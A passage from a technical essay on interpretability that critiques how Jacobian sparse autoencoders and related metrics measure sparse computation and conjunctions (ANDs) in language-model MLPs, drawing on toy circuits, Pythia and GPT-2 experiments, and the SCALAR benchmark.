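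For any two inputs a and b, the neurons fall into four classes. Class A neurons have weight 0.1 for both inputs, and class C neurons have −0.25 for both. Class B1 neurons have 0.1 for a and −0.25 for b, and B2 neurons have the reverse. Out of 1,000 neurons, about 562 are in class A, 188 in each B class and 62 in class C.

The table gives the output of a neuron in each class for a bias of 0.05, ignoring the other inputs. The readout averages the outputs within each class and then computes 4(A + C − B1 − B2). The last column is the slope of this readout with respect to a.

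| a | b | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | Slope in a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

No class computes an AND by itself, but the combination does, with a joint effect of 1.

The active neurons determine the slope at each point. At (0,0) all four classes are active and their slopes cancel, giving 4(0.1 − 0.25 − 0.1 + 0.25) = 0. At (0,1) only A and B2 are active, so the slope is 4(0.1 + 0.25) = 1.4. At (1,1) only A is active, so the slope is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

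Yet switching a on at (0,1) changes the output by exactly 1. As a increases, the output rises with slope 1.4 until a = 0.6, where it reaches 0.84 and the B2 neurons switch off. The slope is 0.4 from there to a = 1, so neither slope alone predicts the total change.

A Jacobian SAE would record only the 0.4, because the output feature is inactive at (0,1) and so is left out of the table. We would then expect removing a to reduce the output by 0.4, but it removes the output completely. For the single AND neuron from earlier, 2·ReLU(a + b − 1.5), the slope of 2 at (1,1) instead overstates the effect of removing a.

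The Hessian is zero at all four points because no neuron is at its bend. Integrated Hessians still detects the conjunction, because the line from (0,0) to (1,1) crosses the bends of the B and C neurons. In the limit of no smoothing, it gives the pair about 121% of the credit and each single input about −10%. With the single AND neuron, the pair gets 43%.

### Why training prefers a dense circuit

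Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, and a readout that averages over more neurons reduces that noise. Newgas estimates that the variance of the readout is proportional to s²/d for the dense circuit and to s/(√d·log²m) for the sparse one. By this estimate, the dense circuit has lower variance as long as s grows more slowly than √d/log²m. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also favours spreading a computation over many small weights.

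The derivation is approximate, and a network with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons is a poor test of the sparse construction. At that size, the connection probability log²m/√d is about 0.67 (using natural logarithms), so the construction would connect each input to about two thirds of the neurons.

However, training produced the dense circuit even when Newgas supplied enough neurons for every pair to have its own.

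With 100 inputs, training began to produce solutions other than the dense circuit when ten inputs were active at once, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. One was roughly 0.4(a + b), which has a joint effect of zero and so isn't an AND.

Language models may be closer to this regime. If Newgas's estimate applied to an MLP with 4,000 neurons and 32 active features, the variance would be about 28 times that of the main experiment. But a real MLP doesn't have to compute every pair, and its features don't occur independently.

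### Dense in neurons, sparse between features

A circuit that uses every neuron can still have very few connections between features. In Newgas's circuit, the AND of a and b uses all 1,000 neurons but is meant to depend on only two inputs. The Jacobian between features sums the contributions of all the neurons, so it can have two large entries for this output however many neurons are involved. A sparse Jacobian therefore doesn't show that only a small group of neurons computes the conjunction.

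Other active inputs interfere with the output. If a and b are both on and we switch on a third input, c, the output rises from 1 to 1.05 on average. If only one of a and b is on, the average output stays at 0. For any particular pair, the output also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of up to about 0.04, assuming that the readout weights are equal within each class. This interference shrinks as the number of neurons grows, but every active input contributes some. We therefore expect the Jacobian to have many small entries in addition to the two large ones.

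Some of those entries may not be small, because the slope with respect to an interfering input can be much larger than the effect of removing it. Suppose the bias is 0.04 instead of 0.05, and a, b and c are all on. Any neuron with a weight of −0.25 for one of the three inputs is off, which leaves only neurons with a weight of 0.1 for all three. The AND of a and b then has the same slope, 0.3, with respect to each of the three inputs. But removing c changes the output from 1.02 to 0.96, while removing a or b reduces it to 0. The Jacobian at this point therefore can't be used to tell the AND's two inputs from the unrelated one.

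The L1 penalty on the Jacobian applies after the sum over neurons, so it wouldn't directly discourage such a circuit from using many neurons. It would discourage interference, though. If 30 unrelated inputs each have a slope of 0.03, they add 0.9 to the penalty, slightly more than the 0.8 from two real connections of 0.4 each. Training could reduce the penalty by finding feature directions with less interference between them, which would make the real connections easier to see. It could also weaken real connections, because the penalty depends only on the size of a slope. This is an inference from toy circuits, whereas Farnik and colleagues experimented on language models whose true conjunctions are unknown.

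*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a similar problem for fixed weights. When features share dimensions, the weights between them must share dimensions too, so some of the weights calculated between features are only side effects of the sharing. In a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, these interference weights overlapped in size with the real ones, so a size threshold couldn't separate them.

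Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports the same overlap in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The Anthropic researchers rewrote the model as about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, features and predictions. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" made "utions" more likely as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. There were helpful and harmful weights of every size.

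The researchers had more success when they ranked the weights by their effect on the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the rewritten model still had more helpful weights than the original had parameters. These experiments didn't look for ANDs, but they give a reason to be careful about counting only slopes above a threshold, as Farnik and colleagues do, because some large slopes may be interference and some small ones may matter.

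### What trained networks do

An AND can be readable from a network that was never trained to compute it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable when few inputs are on. The readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for a and b have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs, which is the same pattern as A + C − B1 − B2.

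When Newgas fixed the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern, and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. Different readouts of the same neurons can also compute other functions. In the trained circuit, for example, (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C gives the XOR of a and b. Finding a readout for "river and bank" in a model therefore doesn't show that any later layer uses it.

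Toy models can also be misleading about whether a computation is spread over neurons at all. A 2025 model by Braun and colleagues seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs with 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its success to an unintended effect of how it represented its inputs. It used random directions that weren't quite perpendicular, which mixed a little of each input into the target outputs of the others. Part of the task was therefore to learn this mixing, which is linear. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, the network did no better than one that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and none of the rest.

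A different loss function did produce sharing. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and trained a similar network on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Doubling an error then multiplies its loss by 16 instead of four, which heavily penalizes ignoring half the inputs. The trained network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Its loss was about 1/26 of the lowest they could get by computing only half of the functions exactly.

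This circuit is fairly sparse, unlike Newgas's. Each input strongly activates five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by moving one input's activity onto another input's neurons. In every pair they tested, the largest output was then the second input's. The task involves no conjunctions, since each output depends on one input, so the result doesn't establish how networks compute ANDs. But it shows that training can produce sparse sharing as well as dense sharing, and that the choice of loss can determine whether sharing appears.

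Later work cited by Adler and Shavit found their output channels for ANDs in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. Other networks mix strategies. The forum post *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* describes a trained network that partly used the predicted shared mechanism, but some of its neurons used an encoding that can store any number of name pairs in two neurons, without superposition.

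All of these networks are tiny, and most have on/off inputs that occur independently. In *Computational superposition in a toy model of the U-AND*, an earlier forum version of the Universal-AND work, Newgas wrote that there was indirect evidence for similar circuits in real language models, but no solid example. The 2026 studies of trained toy networks don't provide one either.

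## Whether the map between features is close enough to linear

Farnik and colleagues accept that a sparse Jacobian doesn't guarantee sparse computation, but they consider it a good indicator because the map from input features to output features is mostly linear. If the map is linear, first derivatives describe it fully and it contains no conjunctions. But a map can pass the tests they used and still contain many conjunctions.

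### One input at a time

Farnik and colleagues start from a real token and pick one active input feature and one active output feature at random. They vary the chosen input from 0 to 5, or to 1 above its observed strength if that is higher, and record the output. They hold all other inputs at their observed strengths. The median strength is 2.5, so this range covers most values that occur in practice.

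Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% resembled a JumpReLU and 2% were neither. A JumpReLU curve here is zero up to some point and a straight line after it, with or without a jump at that point. The remaining 2% mostly bent gradually.

The researchers also subtracted 1 from an input and compared the change in the output with the slope. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the slope predicted the size of the change almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. They then estimated second derivatives along each curve, and the vast majority were effectively zero.

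JSAEs gave more straight lines than ordinary SAEs did. So the Jacobian penalty seems to make the map more linear as well as sparser, and the 88% is partly a result of the training method.

These results make it unlikely that the typical curve bends too sharply for its slope to be meaningful. But the percentages weight every pair equally, and most pairs are barely connected. In Pythia-410m, the median pair has an average absolute slope of about 0.0007, so subtracting 1 from the input should change the output by only that much. Such pairs pass the test easily because a nearly flat curve counts as a straight line. Reporting the strong connections separately would be a fairer test. The failures are also more common than the percentage suggests, since 2.3% of the 1,024 active pairs is about 24 pairs on every token.

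### A product passes the test

The function ab is linear in a when b is fixed, and linear in b when a is fixed, so every curve that Farnik and colleagues could draw for it would be a straight line. Yet the output is pure interaction, because neither input has any effect when the other is zero.

The researchers' second derivatives don't help, because they leave out the mixed one, which is the only one that isn't zero for ab.

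Pythia's MLPs don't multiply features explicitly, but they can approximate a product. While a and b are small, four GELU neurons are enough:

GELU(a + b) + GELU(−a − b) − GELU(a − b) − GELU(b − a) ≈ 3.2·ab

For large positive inputs, the same four neurons approach 2·min(a, b). That function also computes AND for on/off inputs, but its curve rises and then levels off, so the test would detect the bend.

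The single AND neuron, 2·ReLU(a + b − 1.5), doesn't give a straight line either. With b = 1, the output stays at zero until a reaches 0.5, then rises with a slope of 2. By the definition above, this is a JumpReLU curve. Some of the 10% in that group could therefore be conjunctions, though a curve of this shape needn't come from a conjunction.

The next table compares both ANDs with plain sums that have the same slopes at (1,1). It lists the slope for a first, then for b. "Predicted" means the slope times the size of the change.

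| | 2·ReLU(a + b − 1.5) | 2a + 2b | ab | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes at (1,1) | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Slopes at (1,0) | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Drop when a is removed from (1,1): predicted, actual | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Drop when both are removed: predicted, actual | 4, 1 | 4, 4 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Joint effect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At (1,1), the AND neuron has the same Jacobian as 2a + 2b, and ab has the same Jacobian as a + b. For the AND neuron, the Jacobian predicts that removing one input will lower the output by 2, but the output falls by only 1. For ab, the prediction is right when only one input changes but wrong when both are removed.

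Subtracting 1 reveals that the AND neuron in the table is nonlinear because each input has a strength of exactly 1. At more typical strengths, it may not reveal this. For example, a version scaled to inputs of 2.5, ReLU(a + b − 3.75), outputs 1.25 when both inputs are present and 0 when only one is. Subtracting 1 from a lowers the output from 1.25 to 0.25, as the slope of 1 predicts, so this neuron would count among the 97.7% of successes. But removing a completely lowers the output by 1.25, half the predicted 2.5.

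A similar problem affects attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with another. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the estimate's error into a quadratic term, which is usually the larger part, and a remainder. The quadratic term is half the second derivative along the direction of the change, times the square of the size of the change. Computing it takes one Hessian-vector product, without building the whole Hessian.

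For ab, this correction is exact. The slopes predict that removing both inputs changes the output by −2, and the quadratic term adds 1, which gives the true change of −1. For the AND neuron, the correction is zero because a ReLU network's Hessian is zero away from its bends.

### Jumps and missing features

In a sample of 10,000 pairs from layer 3 of Pythia-70m, 97.5% of the changes matched the slope. Another 2.1% formed a distinct cluster, where the slope was near zero but subtracting 1 from the input changed the output a lot. Farnik and colleagues found that these inputs were close to a point where the curve jumps, so the subtraction pushed the output feature down to zero.

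The jump must come from the TopK step after the MLP, because Pythia's MLPs are continuous. Suppose an output feature ranks 32nd with a value of 1.20, and the feature ranked 33rd has a value of 1.19. If subtracting 1 from an input lowers the first value to 1.18 and leaves the other unchanged, the two features trade places. TopK then sets the first feature to zero, so it falls by 1.20 instead of the 0.02 predicted from the slope.

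These cases provide little evidence about conjunctions in the MLP, because the MLP's output barely changed and the large effect came from the rule that selects 32 features.

The TopK step in front of the MLP hides more relevant information, because the Jacobian leaves out inactive features. On a token where a is present and b is absent, adding b would activate the output of ab, but the Jacobian doesn't show this. It shows only how the output depends on features that are present, and recognising an AND also requires knowing what an absent feature would have done.

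*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives a toy example in which the result of a slope-based method depends on its starting point. A small transformer has two attention heads that feed an AND gate. The method found both heads when it started from the intact model and estimated the effect of disturbing each one, but it missed the AND when it started from the disturbed model and estimated the effect of restoring each one. The AND neuron in the table shows the same pattern, with slopes of 2 and 2 at (1,1) and none at (1,0).

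### Slopes that vary between tokens

The map between features is not exactly linear, because the slope for a given pair varies from token to token. Across pairs in Pythia-410m, the median standard deviation of the slope is about 0.00026, compared with a median average size of 0.00068, a variation of very roughly 40%. In the two smaller Pythia models, the variation is about 25%.

A slope can change because the input's own strength changes or because other inputs change. The straight curves suggest that an input's own strength seldom matters much. If so, most of the variation in slope comes from the other inputs, which means the mixed derivatives aren't zero. Farnik and colleagues' measurements therefore contain some evidence of interactions, although the paper doesn't use them for this purpose.

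The evidence is weak, however. The typical pair occurs together on only a handful of tokens, too few for a reliable standard deviation. The slopes are also so small that a curve could bend by 40% and still look flat. Even real variation may not come from a particular partner feature. Every active input shifts the MLP's neurons a little along their curved activation functions, so a slope could vary because of 31 tiny interactions, with no recognisable conjunction among them.

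Varying slopes could still help find a feature's partners in a conjunction. The slope of ab with respect to a is b, so if we recorded this slope on many tokens and compared it with the strength of every other feature, b would match it most closely. Farnik and colleagues compared slopes only with the strengths of the two features they connect, which wouldn't reveal a third feature.

This wouldn't work for the AND neuron. Its slope is 2 on every token where the output is active, and the Jacobian omits the other tokens. The measured slope doesn't vary, so the AND looks like a perfectly linear connection.

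### Letting all the inputs vary

*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) tests how well a single linear map can imitate a whole MLP on ordinary text, where all the inputs change at once. Whipp recorded the vectors entering and leaving each MLP in three small models, mostly on Wikipedia text. He then fitted the linear map plus constant that best predicted the output, and measured how much of the output's variance it explained on held-out text.

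How well a linear map fit depended heavily on the layer. In Pythia-160m, it explained between 45% and 99% of the variance, with 78% in layer 7, which Farnik and colleagues also studied. In GPT-2, the range was 22% to 99.6%, even though the two models have the same size and activation function. The pattern across layers stayed nearly the same when Whipp switched the text to *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles.

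So even the best single linear map misses more than a fifth of what layer 7 does. The curves can still be mostly straight, because the curve for a given pair can be straight on every token but have a different slope on each. Interaction explains only part of what the linear map misses. Some of the rest may come from inputs whose own curves bend, and some from parts of the activation that an SAE wouldn't capture.

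A linear map can explain a high percentage of the variance even when conjunctions are common. Suppose that features are independent, each is present on 1% of tokens, and half of an MLP's outputs copy one feature while the other half compute the AND of two. Each AND is active on only 0.01% of tokens, so the ANDs contribute about 1% of the total variance. The best linear map explains 99% of the variance overall, but only 2% of the variance in the ANDs.

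Whipp found that in the GPT-2 layer where the linear map explained 99.6% of the variance overall, it explained only 16% for the median output coordinate. One direction varied so much more than the others that it determined the overall figure.

Whipp also tested directly for products by adding a small product layer with 16 terms to the best linear map. Across the 36 MLPs in the three models, the median improvement was less than 1 percentage point. The improvement was 3.6 points in Pythia's layer 7 and at most 13 points in any MLP. He concludes that what remains is higher-order or spread over many parts of the MLP.

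That seems right, but it isn't evidence against conjunctions, because sixteen terms can't represent thousands of rare ANDs. One of the three models, llama-160m, has gated MLPs that each multiply 3,072 pairs of numbers. In one of its layers, the linear map left 61% of the variance unexplained, and adding the product terms explained only 0.4 percentage points more. The test found almost no products in a layer that multiplies numbers by design, so we can't use it to conclude that other layers have none.

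We can also measure how much a model's predictions depend on the nonlinear part. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) replaced one MLP at a time with its best linear approximation and recorded the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. The rise ranged from 3.1% to 28.6% among six layers of Pythia-410m, and from 8.6% to 117.9% among five layers of Pythia-160m. GPT-2 Large was much closer to linear, and no replacement raised its perplexity by more than 3.7%.

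Most tokens hardly need the nonlinearity. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the replacement raised the median token's loss by 0.003, but it raised the loss of the worst-affected 5% of tokens by at least 0.45. Balogh tried to predict which tokens these would be by listing 221 that seemed to need the full MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles, then looking for them in other articles. Only 47 of the 149 he found still qualified, because the same word needed the MLP in some contexts but not in others.

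An MLP that computed rare conjunctions would produce this pattern. For example, whether "bank" needs nonlinear processing would depend on whether a river was mentioned. But many other computations that depend on context would produce the same pattern, and Balogh could predict the difficult cases only slightly better than chance. His results show that a high average can hide a minority of strongly nonlinear cases, but they don't show what the MLP does in those cases.

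### Switching off several features together

Ma and colleagues delete random subsets of a prompt's 16 most active SAE features and score the model's behaviour. They keep the rest of the activation the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Because they change features in combination, their experiments can detect a product of features.

Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets. The researchers sample 384 of them, with each feature equally likely to stay or go. They use 256 subsets to fit an additive model, which gives each feature a fixed effect, and the other 128 to test it. Their measure, the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR), is the share of the variance in the scores that the additive model misses:

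SAR₁ = (mean squared error of the best additive model) / (variance of the scores)

SAR₂ is the same quantity for a model that also has a term for each of the 120 pairs. Ma and colleagues prove that the difference between them comes directly from joint effects:

SAR₁ − SAR₂ = Σ (average joint effect of i and j)² / (16 × variance of the scores)

The sum runs over all pairs, and each joint effect is an average over the possible subsets of the other features.

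An AND of two features outputs 1 in a quarter of the subsets, so its variance is 3/16, and its joint effect is 1. SAR₁ is therefore 1/(16 × 3/16) = 1/3. The best additive model, ½a + ½b − ¼, explains the other two thirds of the variance even though neither feature does anything alone. A SAR of 0.05 is therefore less negligible than it may sound, because it should be compared with the 0.33 of a pure AND, not with 1.

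The AND neuron and the product both get this value, because SAR depends only on the on/off outputs.

The additive fit was imperfect in 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. The 18 main combinations, which cover six behaviours in each of three models, are among these, and their median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. In a control where a linear readout replaced the rest of the model, SAR₁ was zero to within rounding error. Copying a name and choosing a verb form were more additive than recalling a fact in all three models.

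Small changes again look more linear than large ones. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight of the nine settings they tried. Including more features can raise SAR₁. When they tested Gemma-3 1B on deciding which of two numbers is greater, SAR₁ rose from 0.046 with six features to 0.087 with 20.

To test whether SAE features are special in this respect, the researchers replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them that span the same directions and have the same total. SAE features had a lower median SAR₁ in all 18 comparisons, but the difference wasn't always meaningful. In Mistral-7B, the medians for verb agreement were 0.0218 for SAE features and 0.1196 for mixtures, while those for comparing numbers were 0.0646 and 0.0656.

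This is some of the better evidence that dictionaries find units whose effects nearly add up. One weakness is that removing some of the mixtures can leave a feature at a negative strength or a strength above its original one, which never happens when the researchers remove whole features. The model may respond less linearly to such activations just because they are unusual.

Adding pairs improved the predictions in all 18 settings. Ma and colleagues measured how well each model ranked the 128 test subsets by their scores, and the average rank correlation was 0.9782 for the additive model and 0.9959 with pairs. Replacing the 120 pairs with 120 random triples gave worse results, so the improvement doesn't just come from having more terms. For factual recall, pairs accounted for 69 to 83% of the variance that the additive model missed in a typical prompt.

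An additive model that ranks subsets with a correlation of 0.978 is good enough for many uses, but it is less adequate for explaining how the underlying model computes something, because any conjunctions would be in the few percent it misses.

Interactions were much larger in a steering experiment, where the researchers added features to change the model's behaviour. They took 16 published features for Llama-3.1 8B, each from a different layer, and tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model's ranking of the combinations by accuracy had a correlation of only 0.5874 with the actual ranking. Adding pairwise terms raised this to 0.7790, though it made the ranking slightly worse in four of the 14 subjects. Some of the interaction may come from the scoring. Each answer is marked right or wrong, so two features that each push halfway towards the right answer can leave the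 score unchanged separately but raise it a lot together.

None of these joint effects can be traced to a particular MLP, because the scores come from the end of the network. The results for different layers also suggest that later computation contributes to the effects. For factual recall in Mistral, SAR₁ fell from 0.266 at layer 8 to 0.055 at layer 24, where much less computation remained. Random mixtures showed a similar decline in most cases, so the features themselves can't fully explain the decline.

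### A test for a single MLP

The missing experiment would remove features in combination, as Ma and colleagues do, but record the output features of one MLP, as Farnik and colleagues do. On a token with 32 active inputs, the joint effect of a and b on an output feature is

f(all) − f(all but a) − f(all but b) + f(all but a and b)

where f is the value of the output feature before TopK, so that changes in rank don't add jumps. To get this for every pair, we would run the MLP once with all the inputs, 32 times with one input removed and 496 times with two removed. These 529 runs give all 15,872 joint effects for the 32 active output features. A sample of 1,000 tokens would take 529,000 runs of a single MLP, which is very little compared with the 300 million tokens that Farnik and colleagues used for training.

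The results should be weighted by the size of the output, or reported separately for strong connections. Otherwise thousands of nearly unconnected pairs would again make the map look linear. For an output feature with five strong inputs, we could also test all 32 subsets of those inputs. This would give a complete table of what the MLP does with them on that token, and an AND would appear as an output that needs two of them together. It would also give a SAR for one MLP, without effects from later layers.

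Removing features can produce activations that never occur in real text, so any conjunction found this way would need checking against natural tokens on which one of the features appears without the other. Repeating the experiment with ordinary SAEs would also be useful. If they showed many more joint effects than JSAEs for the same MLP, the Jacobian penalty would have made the map more linear by changing which features the JSAEs learn.

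If the joint effects were small relative to the outputs, even for strong connections, the Jacobian would adequately describe the MLP in terms of those features. If many were large, the Jacobian would still help narrow down the inputs, but researchers would need the joint effects to work out the rule that combines them.

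## Whether measured sparsity belongs to the model or to the measure

Farnik and colleagues train their dictionaries to have sparse Jacobians, so the sparsity they measure isn't surprising. Training can adjust up to 65,000 feature directions, and it might find sparse connections in almost any network, including one that computes nothing useful. The result is evidence about language models only if the same training produces sparser Jacobians for them than for such a network.

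### Trained and random networks

To test this, Farnik and colleagues also trained JSAEs on Pythia models with weights reset to random values. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m and layer 3 of Pythia-70m, fewer slopes exceeded their thresholds in the trained network than in the random one with both JSAEs and ordinary SAEs, though the difference was small with ordinary SAEs. The Jacobian penalty also increased sparsity by a larger factor in the trained networks.

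Interpretability scores often fail to distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that reconstruction quality often fails too, across Pythia models of many sizes and several ways of randomizing the weights. If Jacobian sparsity does distinguish trained models from random ones, it measures something that those scores don't.

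However, comparing different networks is risky. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, compares a trained and a random version of Pythia-1B. The trained model did better on most tests that use labelled data, but the random one did better on a test of whether removing features disrupts one classifier without disrupting others. *SAEBench* cautions that its tests were designed to compare SAEs on the same network. Simple classifiers reading the activations directly, without an SAE, reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so the activations already differed before any SAE was applied.

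### Counting slopes above a threshold

A commenter on the forum post accompanying the JSAE paper pointed out a similar problem with the Jacobian comparison. Suppose training only made an MLP's outputs four times smaller. Its slopes would also be four times smaller, so fewer of them would exceed a fixed threshold, even though the MLP would still compute the same thing in different units.

Rescaling the slopes can greatly change how many exceed a fixed threshold. If the slopes are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02, about 62% of them exceed 0.01 in absolute value. Dividing them all by four reduces this to 4.6%.

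The penalty's larger benefit in trained networks is open to the same objection. Suppose the penalty only halves every slope. In a network whose slopes start with a standard deviation of 0.02, the share with magnitude above 0.01 falls from 62% to 32%. If the standard deviation starts at 0.005, the share falls from 4.6% to 0.006%. The proportional drop is hundreds of times larger in the second network, but the connections are no more concentrated than before in either one.

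Scale also affects the penalty's weight during training. If the outputs are ten times smaller, the squared error of the output SAE is 100 times smaller, but the slopes are only ten times smaller. With the same λ, the Jacobian penalty has ten times as much weight relative to that error.

The commenter suggested measures that don't depend on scale, such as the ratio of the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) to the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Dooms and Gauderis use a version of this ratio for feature strengths. It is 0 when a single entry is nonzero, 1 when all entries are equally large, and about 0.8 when the entries follow a bell curve.

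Farnik replied that the team had considered and rejected dividing by the L2 norm, because that norm depends too much on the many small slopes and too little on the few large ones. For example, in a table of 1,024 slopes where one is 0.4 and the rest are 0.02 or −0.02, the small slopes make up 72% of the sum of squares. The ratio used by Dooms and Gauderis is then 0.86, which makes the table look denser than one drawn from a bell curve, even though it has one dominant connection.

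Farnik saw more promise in the L4 norm, which uses fourth powers, or the largest slope. In the example, the one large slope accounts for 99% of the sum of fourth powers. Kurtosis, which the commenter also suggested, would work too. It is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square, so it doesn't depend on scale. It is 3 for a bell curve and about 81 for this table.

The paper partly answers the scale objection. If a penalty only shrank the Jacobian, all its norms would fall at about the same rate. If it made the Jacobian sparser, the L1 and L2 norms would fall while the L4 norm and the largest slope stayed nearly the same. In layer 4 of Pythia-70m, Farnik and colleagues found mostly the second pattern, with slight shrinking. This is good evidence that JSAEs have sparser Jacobians than ordinary SAEs, but it doesn't cover the comparison between trained and random networks.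 Farnik agreed that more data on that comparison would be useful, but didn't regard it as a central claim. The paper's abstract nevertheless uses the comparison to conclude that language models seem to learn sparse computation through training.

Dividing by a norm doesn't solve the commenter's second problem, the scale of individual features. If we stretch all activations along one output feature's direction by a factor of ten, every slope leading to that feature grows tenfold. Two equal slopes of 0.1 could become 1 and 0.1, and the table would look sparser even though the computation is the same. Multiplying each slope by the typical strength of its input feature and dividing it by the typical strength of its output feature would partly fix this, because stretching either feature would then make no difference.

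A threshold also ignores the combined effect of weak connections. If 30 inputs each have a slope of 0.009 and a strength of 2.5, together they contribute about 0.68 to the output. A single input with the same strength and a slope of 0.1 contributes only 0.25, but a threshold of 0.01 would count only that input. The forum post on sparsely connected transcoders describes such long tails of weak connections as typical of ordinary SAEs.

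### Cutting connections and measuring the damage

*SCALAR* measures sparsity by removing connections and checking whether the model still makes the same predictions. Its main experiments use a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text. Each basic SAE has 512 features, so two SAEs have 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible connections between their features.

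The procedure ranks the connections with integrated gradients, starting from zero and averaging over 576 samples of text, and keeps only the top n. For each output feature, it sets all unconnected input features to zero, runs the layer, and records that one output. It then measures the KL divergence between the predictions of the original model and the cut version. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero if they are identical.

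Repeating this for 35 values of n, from 1 to 262,144, gives a curve, and the SCALAR score is the area under it. A lower score means the model can lose more connections without changing its predictions.

Cutting connections and measuring the KL divergence avoids some weaknesses of counting slopes. Weak connections count if cutting them together does damage, and an AND that loses one of its inputs switches off, as it should. The KL divergence also doesn't depend on the units of the features, although the ranking of connections does.

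The researchers tried 12 values of λ for each MLP and kept the one with the best score:

| Layer | TopK SAEs | Best JSAEs | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 6,860 | −602% |
| 1 | 55,500 | 41,900 | 24.5% |
| 2 | 156,900 | 141,600 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 134,700 | 153,600 | −14.1% |

The −602% figure reflects a small absolute difference, since the score for that layer is tiny with either kind of SAE, and its uncertainty is 336 percentage points. More importantly, JSAEs were better in only two of the four layers.

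*SCALAR* reports that JSAEs improve on TopK SAEs by 8.54% overall, summed across layers. But the scores in its table add up to about 348,000 for TopK SAEs and 344,000 for JSAEs, an improvement of 1.2%. Counting only the gains in layers 1 and 2 would give 8.3%, close to the published figure. Either way, the overall advantage is small, even with λ chosen separately for each layer to minimize the score.

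The penalty may still have made the connections sparser. The main score also includes reconstruction errors, which change the model's predictions even with every connection in place. Half of the curve's horizontal range covers circuits with more than 131,000 connections, far too many for anyone to read. The score therefore depends heavily on how well the SAEs work when most connections are intact.

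A second version of the score compares the cut model with the uncut SAEs instead of with the original model, which removes most of the effect of reconstruction errors. The best λ reduced this score by 77%, 81% and 91% in layers 0, 1 and 2, but raised it by 46% in layer 3. So the penalty usually made connections more dispensable, but often made reconstruction worse. In layer 2, for example, the λ that gave the 91% reduction made the main score 2.6 times as high as with TopK SAEs.

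The second score can also be misleading. If the output features didn't depend on the input features at all, cutting connections would change nothing and the score would be a perfect zero. Sparsity is informative only when the features still carry the information that the model uses.

### Larger dictionaries and relative scores

*SCALAR* couldn't train JSAEs across whole transformer blocks because attention makes the Jacobian too large, so it proposes Staircase SAEs, which need no Jacobian. The SAE at the first position uses one set of features, the next uses that set plus a new one, and so on. A feature that passes through a layer unchanged can keep the same dictionary entry, so it needs only one connection to its later copy. With separately trained SAEs, the same feature might split into several entries and appear to have many connections. The SAEs share their weights, so the additional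 features require only about 1.5% more parameters.

Staircase SAEs seem to do much better than TopK SAEs on the relative score, which divides the area under the curve by the number of possible connections. The improvement was 60% across feedforward blocks (the MLP with its skip connection and normalization) and 63% across whole transformer blocks. Across whole blocks, however, the undivided score was 29% worse overall. The results for each block show where the relative gain comes from:

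| Block | Possible connections, compared with TopK SAEs | Score before dividing | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 7% better | 53% better |
| 1 | 6 times | 65% worse | 73% better |
| 2 | 12 times | 107% worse | 83% better |
| 3 | 20 times | 126% worse | 89% better |

In block 3, the area is about 2.26 times as large as with TopK SAEs, but it looks 89% smaller after being divided by the number of possible connections, which is 20 times as large. The larger denominator accounts for the entire improvement in blocks 1 to 3. *SCALAR* warns that adding inactive features can inflate relative sparsity, and that undivided scores can favour small, densely connected dictionaries.

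Someone reading a circuit usually cares more about how many connections matter than about their share of all possible connections. By that standard, Staircase SAEs helped across only the first of four feedforward blocks. The undivided score got worse across the other three, but the gain across the first was large enough to improve the total by 19%. In GPT-2 small, the relative score improved by 39%. In a blind comparison, people preferred the TopK feature 348 times and the Staircase feature 342 times, so the Staircase features seemed no harder to interpret.

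### Sparse replacements with the wrong slopes

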